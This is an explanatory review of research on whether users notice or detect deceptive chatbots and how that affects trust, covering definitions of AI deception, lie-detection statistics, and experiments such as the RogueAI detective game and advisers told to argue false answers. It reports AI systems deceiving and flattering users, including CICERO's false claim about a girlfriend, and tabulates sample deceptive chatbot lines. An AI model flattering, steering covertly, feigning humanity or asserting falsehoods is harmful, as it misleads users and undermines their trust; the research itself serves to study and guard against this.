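# User perceptions of deceptive and misleading conversational AI: what studies find about trust and detection

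## What counts as deception by a chatbot, and how trust and detection are measured

A chatbot, or conversational AI system, is a computer program that people talk to in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to compose replies. People ask chatbots for facts, advice, shopping tips and company, and some of the replies mislead them. A chatbot may flatter a user, sound surer than the evidence allows, favour a product without disclosing it, or claim to be a person. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction use experiments and surveys to study whether users notice this and how it affects their beliefs, behaviour and trust. The results are easy to misread because "deception", "detection" and "trust" each have more than one meaning in this research.

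### Deception with and without intent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* starts from the dictionary definition of lying as making a false statement with the intention to deceive. Philosophers dispute this definition. Deception is a broader concept, and an old definition of it, "to cause to believe what is false", does not require intent. Critics call that definition too broad because it counts honest mistakes as deception, as *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recounts. Other philosophers want to broaden it further to include silence that leaves a false belief uncorrected.

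Requiring intent raises the question of whether a language model has beliefs and goals, which can't be settled from a transcript. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) avoid this question in *AI Deception* by counting a system as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in people as a means to some outcome other than truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. Their test is whether the same pattern of behaviour would count as deceptive in a human. A 2025 survey, also titled *AI Deception*, likewise looks at a signal's effect on its receiver and its benefit to the sender, and Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, judges a statement by how it affects the listener's beliefs. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, stays closer to the traditional idea by requiring that a deceptive system at least be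 able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the broad definition is useful for sorting risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced a given sentence. For example, a model may repeat a popular misconception simply because the false sentence was the more likely continuation in its training text. The paper accepts, however, that deceptive behaviour can do practical harm whether or not anyone shows it was intended.

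That concession is enough for research on users, which measures their beliefs, choices or ratings. Users can't see the model's internals either. In many experiments, the researcher also supplies the intent by instructing the chatbot to flatter or sell. The researcher then knows which conversations were deceptive and can score users accordingly. Such experiments can't show that a commercial chatbot deceives without such instructions.

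The number of cases counted as deception depends on how broadly the term is defined. The media scholar Simone Natale uses "banal deception" for misleading effects that are part of a technology's ordinary working. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) apply the term to ChatGPT in a survey, *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, and don't require the system to have a motive or goal, so they include oversimplified and outdated answers. Park and colleagues, by contrast, distinguish ordinary confabulation (a chatbot making things up) from the learned deception they study. An outdated population figure would therefore count as deception under the first definition but as plain error under the second. In a position paper, *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) add that users contribute to banal deception by filling the gaps in a machine's performance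 with their own social expectations, but they present no data of their own on how often this happens.

### Four forms of misleading behaviour

| Form | What makes it misleading | Example of a chatbot's line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Agreement, flattery or validation that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant | "Quitting with no savings is a bold, brilliant plan." |
| False reassurance | A wrong or unsupported message that all is well, or that an answer is certain | "That mole is harmless, so you can skip the doctor." |
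| Covert steering | A push toward a choice or belief, with the goal hidden | "The Marlow is a boutique gem; the other hotel has rooms." |
| False claim about identity | A claim to be human, or to have a human body, past or feelings | "I'm a nurse too, and I still remember my first night shift." |

Researchers disagree most about where sycophancy begins. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, is a tendency to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition works for trivia but less well for questions about a business plan or a quarrel with a sister, which may have no true answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) doesn't require a factual error. It defines a response as sycophantic if affirming the user displaces independent judgement or a correction the user needed. Under this definition,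 warmth, politeness and sincere agreement don't count by themselves.

These forms of deception overlap. Telling an anxious user that a mole is harmless is false reassurance whatever the user hoped, and it is also sycophancy if the chatbot is echoing the user's hope. Covert steering can mislead even when every sentence is true. The recommended hotel may well be charming, but the user wrongly believes that the adviser is neutral. False identity claims also mislead users about the speaker, so the Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025) separates deception about what a system is from deception by misleading content. Park and colleagues describe a real case in which CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play the strategy game *Diplomacy*, went offline for ten minutes and then told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

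Writing deceptive chatbot lines reliably for an experiment takes some work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) generated test conversations from written instructions to compliment the user's taste, to give the favoured option two or three warm sentences and its rival exactly one plain one, or to claim a lived memory or a physical sensation. Two coders then checked a random sample. Of seven turns meant to be sycophantic, one coder confirmed five and the other six. Since even coders looking for flattery didn't always find it, a participant who misses it may have been shown little of it.

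Experiments usually compare against a baseline chatbot, which is used as its maker supplies it, with no added instruction to flatter, challenge or persuade. This baseline may not be neutral. If it already flatters users, the experiment measures only the effect of the extra flattery.

### The truth default and the 54% baseline

People generally assume that what they hear is honest until something makes them suspicious. The communication researcher Timothy Levine calls this the truth default in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*. He argues that it doesn't even occur to people that they perhaps shouldn't believe the speaker. He considers this sensible because most people are honest most of the time and communication couldn't function otherwise, but it leaves people open to the occasional lie. A related term, truth bias, refers to the share of messages that people judge honest. In Levine's first experiment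 on the subject, participants still leaned toward belief even after the researchers had deliberately made them suspicious.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) is the source of the standard figure for how well people detect lies. It pooled 206 documents with 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Overall, they believed about 57% of statements, which reflects the truth bias.

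One consequence is that 54% is partly a product of how many lies the experimenters included. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, sets out the formula that he and Hee Sun Park proposed:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Bond and DePaulo's rates give an overall accuracy of 54% when honest messages and lies are equally common. With the same ability, judges would score about 60% if nine in ten messages were honest and about 48% if nine in ten were lies.

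Levine suggests that people detect lies slightly better than chance because a few people are transparently bad liars, while most lie well and look just as honest when lying. He notes that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies afterwards, from evidence or a confession.

It's unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. A typed reply has no shaky voice, so the transparent liar may have no counterpart. But a user can stop and look a claim up, which resembles how people discover lies in ordinary life. The truth default may also be weaker with chatbots. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) collected open-ended answers in which 19 participants said they trust chatbots by default, 31 said they distrust them by default, and the other 149 didn't mention trust. Their silence is hard to interpret, since a person with a truth default wouldn't think to mention it.

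### Noticing, detection and chance

Users count as noticing deception if they say, unprompted or in answer to a later question, that something seemed wrong. Detection is stricter because users must correctly identify which speaker, message or product was deceptive, and researchers score their answers against the truth. Either can happen without the other. A user may become suspicious of an honest chatbot, or may notice nothing during a chat but pick out the deceptive message when a researcher asks, because the question interrupts the truth default, the assumption that others are being honest.

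To measure whether participants noticed deception, experimenters often end a session with an open question, such as "Did anything about the chatbot strike you as odd?" They have to ask it before the debriefing, in which researchers explain what they did to participants and why, or hindsight will affect the answers. Outside the laboratory, researchers can look for visible signs of doubt. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sorted 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation, and in 28.7% of those, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. This figure isn't a detection rate, because the transcripts don't establish who was right, and a user who checked the answer elsewhere without saying so would appear to have accepted it.

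Measuring detection requires tracking more numbers. Suppose a user has 100 conversations, 50 of them deceptive, and flags 10 as deceptive, 8 of them correctly.

| | User flags it | User lets it pass | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive conversation | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Honest conversation | 2 | 48 | 50 |

The hit rate, or share of deceptive conversations that the user flags, is 8 out of 50, or 16%. The false-alarm rate, the share of honest conversations that the user flags wrongly, is 2 out of 50, or 4%. The user has classified 8 + 48 = 56 conversations correctly, so overall accuracy is 56%. That beats chance, and it is slightly better than Bond and DePaulo's average, yet 42 of the 50 deceptive conversations went by. (Terms vary. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, a study with language models as the judges, call the hit rate "deception accuracy" and report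 "truth accuracy" beside it, which for this user would be 96%.)

When deceptive and honest conversations are equally common, overall accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Accuracy therefore measures the gap but not how often users flag conversations overall. A deeply suspicious user who flags 90% of deceptive conversations and 78% of honest ones scores 56%. A much less suspicious user with the same 12-point gap would get the same score but have a very different experience with a chatbot.

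Accuracy is even less informative when the numbers of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations are unequal. If only 5 of the 100 conversations were deceptive and the first user's rates stayed the same, that user's accuracy would rise to 92%, but a user who never flagged anything would score 95%.

In a forced choice, the participant meets two speakers, knows that one of them is deceptive, and must say which. Chance is 50%, as before, but the participant cannot judge both honest, so reluctance to accuse no longer lowers the score. This can make a large difference. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, treats suspicion as a quantity that varies between conversations and is higher on average for deceptive ones. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for deceptive and honest conversations, the user who flagged 16% of deceptive conversations and 4% of honest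 ones should pick the deceptive speaker about 70% of the time in a forced choice. Someone who scores 70% in such a test may therefore still miss five in six deceptions when nobody has warned them.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's much-used 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Applied to a chatbot, trust is the user's belief that the program is competent, honest or well-meaning. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on its advice. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. A user may trust a chatbot but have no time to consult it, or distrust it but copy its answer anyway because a deadline is close.

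Researchers use rating scales to measure trust and related impressions. For example, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) measures how authentic a chatbot seems by asking users how much they agree with statements such as "The LLM agent's messages seemed insincere". A good scale combines several items and comes with evidence that answers to them correlate, but its labels can mislead. The Trust-In-LLMs Index, which *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) validated on 1,000 US respondents, has a component named "reliance on LLMs" that consists of questionnaire answers rather than observed behavior.

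*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual measures of reliance. Simple agreement with the chatbot is the crudest, since the user may have already held the same opinion. Switch fraction avoids this problem by recording how often people abandon their own first answer for the chatbot's. Weight of advice measures how far people move a numerical estimate toward the chatbot's. Someone who guesses 100, is told 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, for a weight of 0.5. These measures suit a task with one piece of advice and one decision, but they fit poorly with a long conversation in which the user takes a phrase from one reply and a framing from another.

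Some experiments pay a bonus for correct decisions or use a trust game, in which one player hands over a sum and hopes for a return. Participants who defer to a chatbot out of politeness can then end up with less money. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on AI systems that explain their outputs, recommends measuring trust with questionnaires and reliance through behaviour, and warns against using either to measure the other. A survey of user studies, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), offers some support for this warning, as it found several studies in which ratings and behaviour did not match.

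Calibrated trust is trust, or reliance, that is high when the chatbot is right and low when it is wrong, so more trust is not better in itself. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and the opposite error is now usually called undertrust. Researchers can test calibration by planting errors among a chatbot's answers and comparing how often users follow the right and wrong ones. A user who follows 90% of both is very trusting but shows no calibration. Distinguishing calibration from the amount of trust is especially important for chatbots because, as Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, people often base their trust on fluency and social cues, which are poor evidence that a system deserves it.

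Asking about trust can also change it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, showed survey respondents a plausible-sounding chatbot error. Some who hadn't known that such errors occur appear to have lost trust immediately. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

Experimenters randomly assign participants to different chatbots, such as a flattering one and a baseline one, to find out what causes a change in trust. With enough participants, the groups differ on average only in which chatbot they used. Experimenters often report the resulting difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around their average, so that results from different scales can be compared. Authenticity ratings in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* had a standard deviation of 1.44 points, so an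 effect of 0.4 standard deviations on that scale would be a shift of just under 0.6 points.

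## Whether people can tell a deceptive or unreliable chatbot from an honest one

People have their best chance of catching a deceptive chatbot when they know that one is present and can question it alongside an honest one. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) gave visitors to an Italian-language science festival both advantages in a detective game played over three days. The players still did only slightly better than chance.

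### Questioning two chatbots when one may lie

Each game begins with a short case file. In one case, somebody has sent an insulting email from a festival's account. In another, a thief has used a university's bank passwords to buy parts for a small supercomputer, and in the third, a supervillain disguised as a superhero has robbed a research facility. The two suspects are chatbots that both run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the game randomly makes one the culprit. The innocent chatbot has instructions never to lie. The culprit may lie but doesn't have to, so the player can't expose it with a single logical trick like the one that solves the old riddle about two guards, one of whom always lies. The player can ask each chatbot up to four questions, and neither chatbot sees the other's conversation. The player then chooses which one to "shut off" and learns whether the choice was right.

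Players completed 415 games and chose correctly in 235 of them, or 56.6%. Coin tosses would give 207.5 correct choices on average, with a standard deviation of √(415 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 10.2. The players' score is 27.5 games above that average, which is 2.7 standard deviations, and luck alone would produce a gap of that size less than 1% of the time. Players were therefore probably picking up a real signal, but a weak one. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true success rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 52% to 61%. (These sums treat every game as independent, although visitors could play more than once.)

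Under the bell-curve model of suspicion from the previous section, 56.6% accuracy in a forced choice corresponds to about 55% accuracy in judging single conversations when half are deceptive. Bond and DePaulo found almost exactly the same accuracy for lies between people. A user with this ability who wrongly flagged 4% of honest conversations would flag only 6% or 7% of deceptive ones.

Asking more questions didn't help. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. In about two-thirds of games, players asked both chatbots much the same questions, but this wasn't clearly linked to success. Players who accused a chatbot outright did worse than those who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%), and so did players who asked about specific facts of the case (52.8% against 59.5%). An accusation may let the culprit give a convincing denial. Players chose their own tactics, so those who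 were already struggling may also have been more likely to resort to accusations.

The transcripts did contain clues. On average, the culprit asked 0.36 questions per answer, three times as many as the innocent chatbot. It used a hedging expression such as "perhaps" or "I don't remember" in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the innocent chatbot, and wrote slightly less, about 71 words compared with 75. Candussio and colleagues fed these features into a logistic regression, a statistical model that weighs several clues to predict one of two outcomes. It identified the culprit in 75.6% of games that had not been used to fit it. Questions had the most weight in the model and length the least, but simply picking the chatbot that wrote less was still right 60.8% of the time.

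The researchers conclude that players overlooked a reliable sign of the culprit, which lay more in how it spoke than in what it claimed. The model outperformed players by 19 points, but it had learned from hundreds of finished games with the solutions attached, whereas festival visitors found out the solution only after choosing. The researchers may also have partly created the sign themselves, because their instructions in all three cases told the culprit to divert certain questions about the crime. A chatbot with different instructions might lie without turning questions back on the person asking.

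Other features of the setting limit how far the result generalizes. The players were festival visitors of unknown experience, and all of them played in Italian against one model. The cases were fictional, so players couldn't look anything up. The differences in accuracy between the three cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Accuracy was lowest in the superhero case, at 46.7%. If the difference is real, it may be because the culprit was keeping up a false identity as well as a false story.

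### Bad advice without a warning

Chatbot users are rarely warned that the system may be lying, and neither were the 15 participants in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told them they were testing a new cybersecurity chatbot and asked them to use it while configuring a Windows computer for working from home. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks, but for the last two the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters.

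Eight of the 15 participants carried out all the bad advice and another four carried out some of it. People resisted most when the chatbot told them to skip encryption or disable the screen lock, because this clashed with what they already knew. They generally accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which is wrong but sounds sensible because one program might catch what another misses. The study is small. Its task sheets also told participants to act "based on the advice" of the chatbot, so some may have followed instructions they doubted, as the remark in the paper's title suggests.

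In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips using a chatbot, and researchers planted plausible misinformation in its answers. According to a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the participants who relied on the chatbot too much hesitated over false statements but still accepted them. They also tended to paste in whole paragraphs and skip reading the material first.

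### Advisers with a record of being right or wrong

A user who falls for one bad answer might still learn to distrust the chatbot after several. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments with the same basic procedure:

1. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that students averaged about 49%.
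2. They then discussed five of these questions, one at a time, with an adviser and answered each of them again. The adviser was a chatbot with instructions to argue for an assigned answer and permission to lie.
3. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time ("helpful"), half the time ("mixed") or never ("unhelpful").
4. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The researchers recorded how many participants switched.

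Participants were told in the consent form that the study involved some deception, and in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct, but not that it would argue for an assigned answer. The adviser agreed with the participant in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two, so participants couldn't judge its quality by how often it agreed with them.

Participants in some groups learned the correct answer after every conversation. The table gives the share who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. In the first two experiments, participants had felt unsure about this question. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. In the fourth, participants were again confident, but only half of them were right.

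| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, chatbot | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, chatbot | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4, chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
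| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

People who received feedback adjusted to the adviser's record, but only partly in the first experiment, where 61% still took the answer of a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row. Based on participants' low confidence, the researchers estimated that about 40% would have changed their answers by chance anyway.

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no difference. In the second experiment, the three groups were within two points of one another. The first two experiments took place at different times, so in the third the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, and they found the same pattern. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded 48% of participants to abandon a correct answer, although their average confidence in these answers was 95%. The researchers estimated that about 3% would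 have switched by chance. The always-right chatbot persuaded 38%, but the difference isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers.

In the third experiment, 67% of people who received feedback accepted a previously helpful chatbot's first false answer, on the fifth question, compared with 38% of people without feedback. Feedback had taught them that the chatbot was reliable, which made them more likely to accept the answer. It therefore helped them judge the chatbot's record but not recognise the false answer. This kind of learning would make people more vulnerable to a chatbot that is honest for a long time and then deceives once.

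Participants relied heavily on the chatbot from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin wary and grow more trusting. In the fourth experiment, the chatbot persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in their first conversation, before it had any track record. That rate rose to 90% after a perfect record, a difference that could be due to chance, and fell to 55% after a mixed one.

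Participants' stated opinions of the chatbots didn't always match their behavior. In the first experiment, people rated the unhelpful chatbot's reliability at just 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet most had accepted its last answer. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants reported that the mixed and unhelpful chatbots had made more incorrect statements than the helpful one, but they had relied on all three equally.

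Participants were also poor at working out why a chatbot was wrong. Those who had met the unhelpful chatbot in the first experiment thought it almost as likely to have made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) as to have been deliberately instructed to mislead them (5.9), so they had noticed a problem without identifying it as deception. This could matter outside the laboratory because users can double-check a careless adviser's work but may need to avoid an adviser with a hidden goal altogether.

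Earlier studies give some reason to think that people can do better. Jones and colleagues describe two experiments, from 2000 and 2021, in which participants learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. In the first, advisers gave numerical estimates, and a wild guess may have exposed an ignorant adviser. In the second, participants gave more credit to advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works if participants are usually right themselves. The 2026 experiments removed both aids by using two-choice questions, selected so that participants got about half of them wrong. A user who knows a subject fairly well may therefore be better at judging advisers than the students in those experiments were.

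### Human advisers, one-line hints and the advantage of truth

In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a hint, a line reading "The correct answer is:" followed by the adviser's choice. Conversations changed 42% of final answers overall and hints changed 17%, so the chatbot's arguments clearly had some effect. But on the researchers' main measure, a good record helped hints about as much as it helped conversations. Participants may have learned that the chatbot's answers tended to be right, without any need for rapport.

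That explanation fits less well with the fourth experiment, in which some participants got advice from another participant. The 263 people taking advice, recruited online, weren't told whether "an advisor" was a person or OpenAI's GPT-5. Across all five conversations, they settled on the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. A perfect record also made almost no difference for human advisers, as the table shows.

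The transcripts suggest a reason. The human advisers often didn't understand the answers they had to defend, and 35% of their conversations in support of a true answer contained a false statement, such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Participants who then learned that such an adviser had been right may not have given the adviser much credit. The chatbot's messages were also about four times as long.

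*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) gives some evidence against another possible explanation, that the human advisers made too little effort. The human persuaders in its quiz experiment had an incentive to succeed, but Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet still swayed more people than they did, toward both correct and incorrect answers. Deceptive human persuaders also lowered quiz-takers' accuracy, to 62.4%, 7.8 percentage points below that of people who took the quiz alone.

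If false positions are harder to defend, people might catch a deceptive chatbot by arguing with it. To test whether true answers have an advantage, Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record couldn't distort the comparison. Chatbots persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them when arguing for a true answer and 71% when arguing for a false one. The gap varied with participants' confidence, from about 1 percentage point among those who were 50% confident in their original answer to about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

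This makes sense, since someone who firmly knows the right answer can see what is wrong with an argument against it. But people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. Confidence wasn't a reliable guide in these experiments either. Of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, although the researchers had deliberately chosen tricky questions.

One-line hints produced no truth advantage, so the advantage seems to arise in discussion. Part of it came from chatbots giving up the positions they were told to defend. In one question, participants had to say when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and chatbots instructed to argue for day 5 gave up in 54% of conversations. When the researchers excluded all conversations in which a chatbot gave up, the overall advantage fell just short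 of statistical significance, but its connection with confidence remained. GPT-5 never gave up in its 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the sourdough question by then, but they think the newer model was also better at sticking to its instructions.

Human advisers in the fourth experiment had a larger truth advantage than GPT-5. They succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. Their success rate was lowest, at 26%, when they had to defend a false answer they had initially rejected. Part of the explanation may be that some advisers were what Levine calls transparent liars. The data can't establish this because the difference between the human and chatbot truth advantages was not statistically significant.

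Participants who resisted a falsehood learned little from it about the chatbot's reliability. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback who disagreed with the chatbot accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Yet by the fifth question, those who had been arguing with an always-wrong chatbot relied on it no less than the others did. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was a bad adviser.

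### Which tactics worked, and on whom

The four experiments produced 3,563 conversations, and Jones and colleagues had another language model label the tactics in each. Chatbots made at least one false statement in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer. Hardly any advisers, human or chatbot, misled people with true statements alone. This is mildly encouraging because users can look up false statements, but participants were told not to consult outside sources.

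Flattery was the tactic most consistently linked with successful persuasion. After accounting for other tactics, the researchers found that the odds of persuading a participant were 1.83 times as high when the chatbot flattered them, equivalent to a chance of about 65% rather than 50%. Chatbots could simply be flattering people who were already changing their minds, so the researchers also examined the chatbots' opening messages separately and still found the link. This is only a correlation, and flattery isn't essential to persuasion. GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

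Chatbots that made misleading statements also succeeded more often, though the people checking the labels often disagreed about what counted as misleading. Success was less common when chatbots appealed to authority or acknowledged the participant's view ("that's a common thought"). These links disappeared once the researchers accounted for other features of the conversation, including how much the participant resisted.

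Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability initially answered those questions more accurately, but they were no harder to persuade. Students who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. Scoring one standard deviation higher on this trait was associated with a drop of about 4 percentage points in the chance of being persuaded. That is much smaller than the 46-point gap that feedback created between helpful and unhelpful chatbots in the third experiment.

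Participants did not gain or lose money based on their answers, and each had only five short conversations. Most were students at one American university. People making real decisions might argue harder with a chatbot or check its claims.

### Searching for faults

Testing a chatbot for problems can increase people's trust in it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to find out whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants held 551 conversations on topics they chose and could flag anything that seemed wrong. They often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards than before, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who had trusted it more at the start were less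 likely to flag anything.

*Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, a University of Maryland article about the project, reports that many participants tested the chatbot with a few trick questions and assumed it was reliable if it passed. They looked for blatant faults, such as political favouritism or help with crimes, and could miss subtler bias. A professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations reassured them.

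This increase in trust may be reasonable. Someone who expects constant bigotry and finds one clumsy answer has good reason to think better of the chatbot. Judging whether participants became better or worse calibrated would require an independent measure of how often this chatbot's answers were faulty, which user flags can't provide. But it's hard to justify treating a failure to find faults as strong evidence of reliability when the person doesn't know how to look for them. Tolsdorf believes that ordinary users lack effective strategies for this, especially for spotting implicit bias or social manipulation.

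The festival players had similar difficulty. Both groups had been told to be suspicious, so the truth default can't fully explain their poor results. They lacked cues that separate good answers from bad ones. A confident tone and fast replies accompany both true and false answers, and a culprit can give a detailed alibi as easily as an innocent suspect.

More useful cues exist, but they seem to vary by situation. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, chatbots defending a false answer used less mathematics and acknowledged the participant's view more often, whereas the deceptive chatbot in *RogueAI* hedged and asked questions back. A person who learned from *RogueAI* to distrust hedging might be misled elsewhere, because honest chatbots also hedge when they are unsure.

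Working out which cues to use requires knowing which answers were false. The statistical model in *RogueAI* had this information for hundreds of games. Students who received feedback had it for four conversations. That was enough for them to learn whom to rely on, but there is no sign that they learned to recognise a false argument. Participants probing for faults had only their own impressions, and many of them treated finding no faults as evidence that the chatbot was sound.

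Outside an experiment, feedback is usually slower and harder to interpret. A person who follows a chatbot's career advice may not know for years whether it was good, and a rejected job application could have many causes. Jones and colleagues tested only the two extremes, an authoritative answer after every conversation or none at all. Researchers still do not know how much people learn from partial feedback, such as a recipe that fails or a website that contradicts the chatbot.

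## Confident errors, false reassurance and misleading explanations

Without feedback, chatbot users have to judge an answer by the answer itself and by what they already know. Some have reason to doubt it because it contradicts something they have learned, its reasoning has a gap, or somebody has asked them to look for mistakes. Others, such as a person who asks about an unfamiliar symptom and gets a fluent, certain reply, may have no reason to doubt it. When users believe a wrong answer, only those who had reason to doubt it have missed a chance to catch the error.

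### Certain wording and unfamiliar questions

Chatbots often word wrong answers as firmly as right ones. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in each of five languages and prompted them to include a phrase showing how sure they were. Answers with a strong phrase such as "I am 100% sure it is" were wrong 15% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 39% for the larger version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 49% for the smaller one. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain than when it didn't, but the Llama models were not.

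The researchers then tested how people respond to such phrases. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", half in each language. Below each question was only the beginning of a chatbot's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the chatbot or look the answer up, with only this wording to go on.

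On average, participants relied on strongly worded answers 65% of the time, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely even more on plain answers ("The answer is...") than on emphatic ones, and that models rarely express doubt unless prompted.

To estimate how often people would rely on wrong answers, the researchers multiplied two rates:

overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

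For GPT-4o in English, the risk is 66.3% × 11.3%, or 7.5%, so about one in 13 of its confident answers would be both wrong and relied on. The risk is 11.7% for GPT-4o in Japanese. For the smaller Llama model, it is 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. Newer models make fewer mistakes on exam questions like these, which would lower the risk even if people relied on confident wording as much as before.

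These are calculations, since no participant saw a wrong answer. Multiplying the rates assumes that people rely on a confident phrase equally often whether the answer after it is right or wrong. That is plausible for someone who knows nothing about Kiribati, but a person who knows a little might reject an absurd answer, so the formula best describes users with no reason to suspect an error. The error rates also come from exam questions, while the reliance rates come from geography trivia.

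Adding more hedges may not help in every language. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, but the same bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so it probably gives less warning.

Tone seems to matter less when people can read the whole answer. In *"But it sounded confident"* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, judged 15 short exchanges about common health problems. Some of the chatbot's answers were confident and others tentative. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident either way, and its tone had little influence on whether they said they would follow its advice. Unlike the people in the geography task, they could judge the advice itself, because it covered complaints such as heartburn and rashes that many had probably encountered before.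 The survey is a weak test of tone, though, because the researchers didn't vary tone and accuracy independently.

### Lay readers and inaccurate medical advice

Earlier evidence suggested that lay people could hardly tell good medical advice from bad. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers for accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 lay participants each read ten answers, some from doctors and some from GPT-3, without knowing which were which. They rated on five-point scales how trustworthy each answer was and how inclined they were to follow its advice.

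| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness | Inclination to follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on all three measures, although the differences weren't statistically significant. In a separate experiment, participants guessed correctly only about half the time whether a doctor or an AI system had written an answer.

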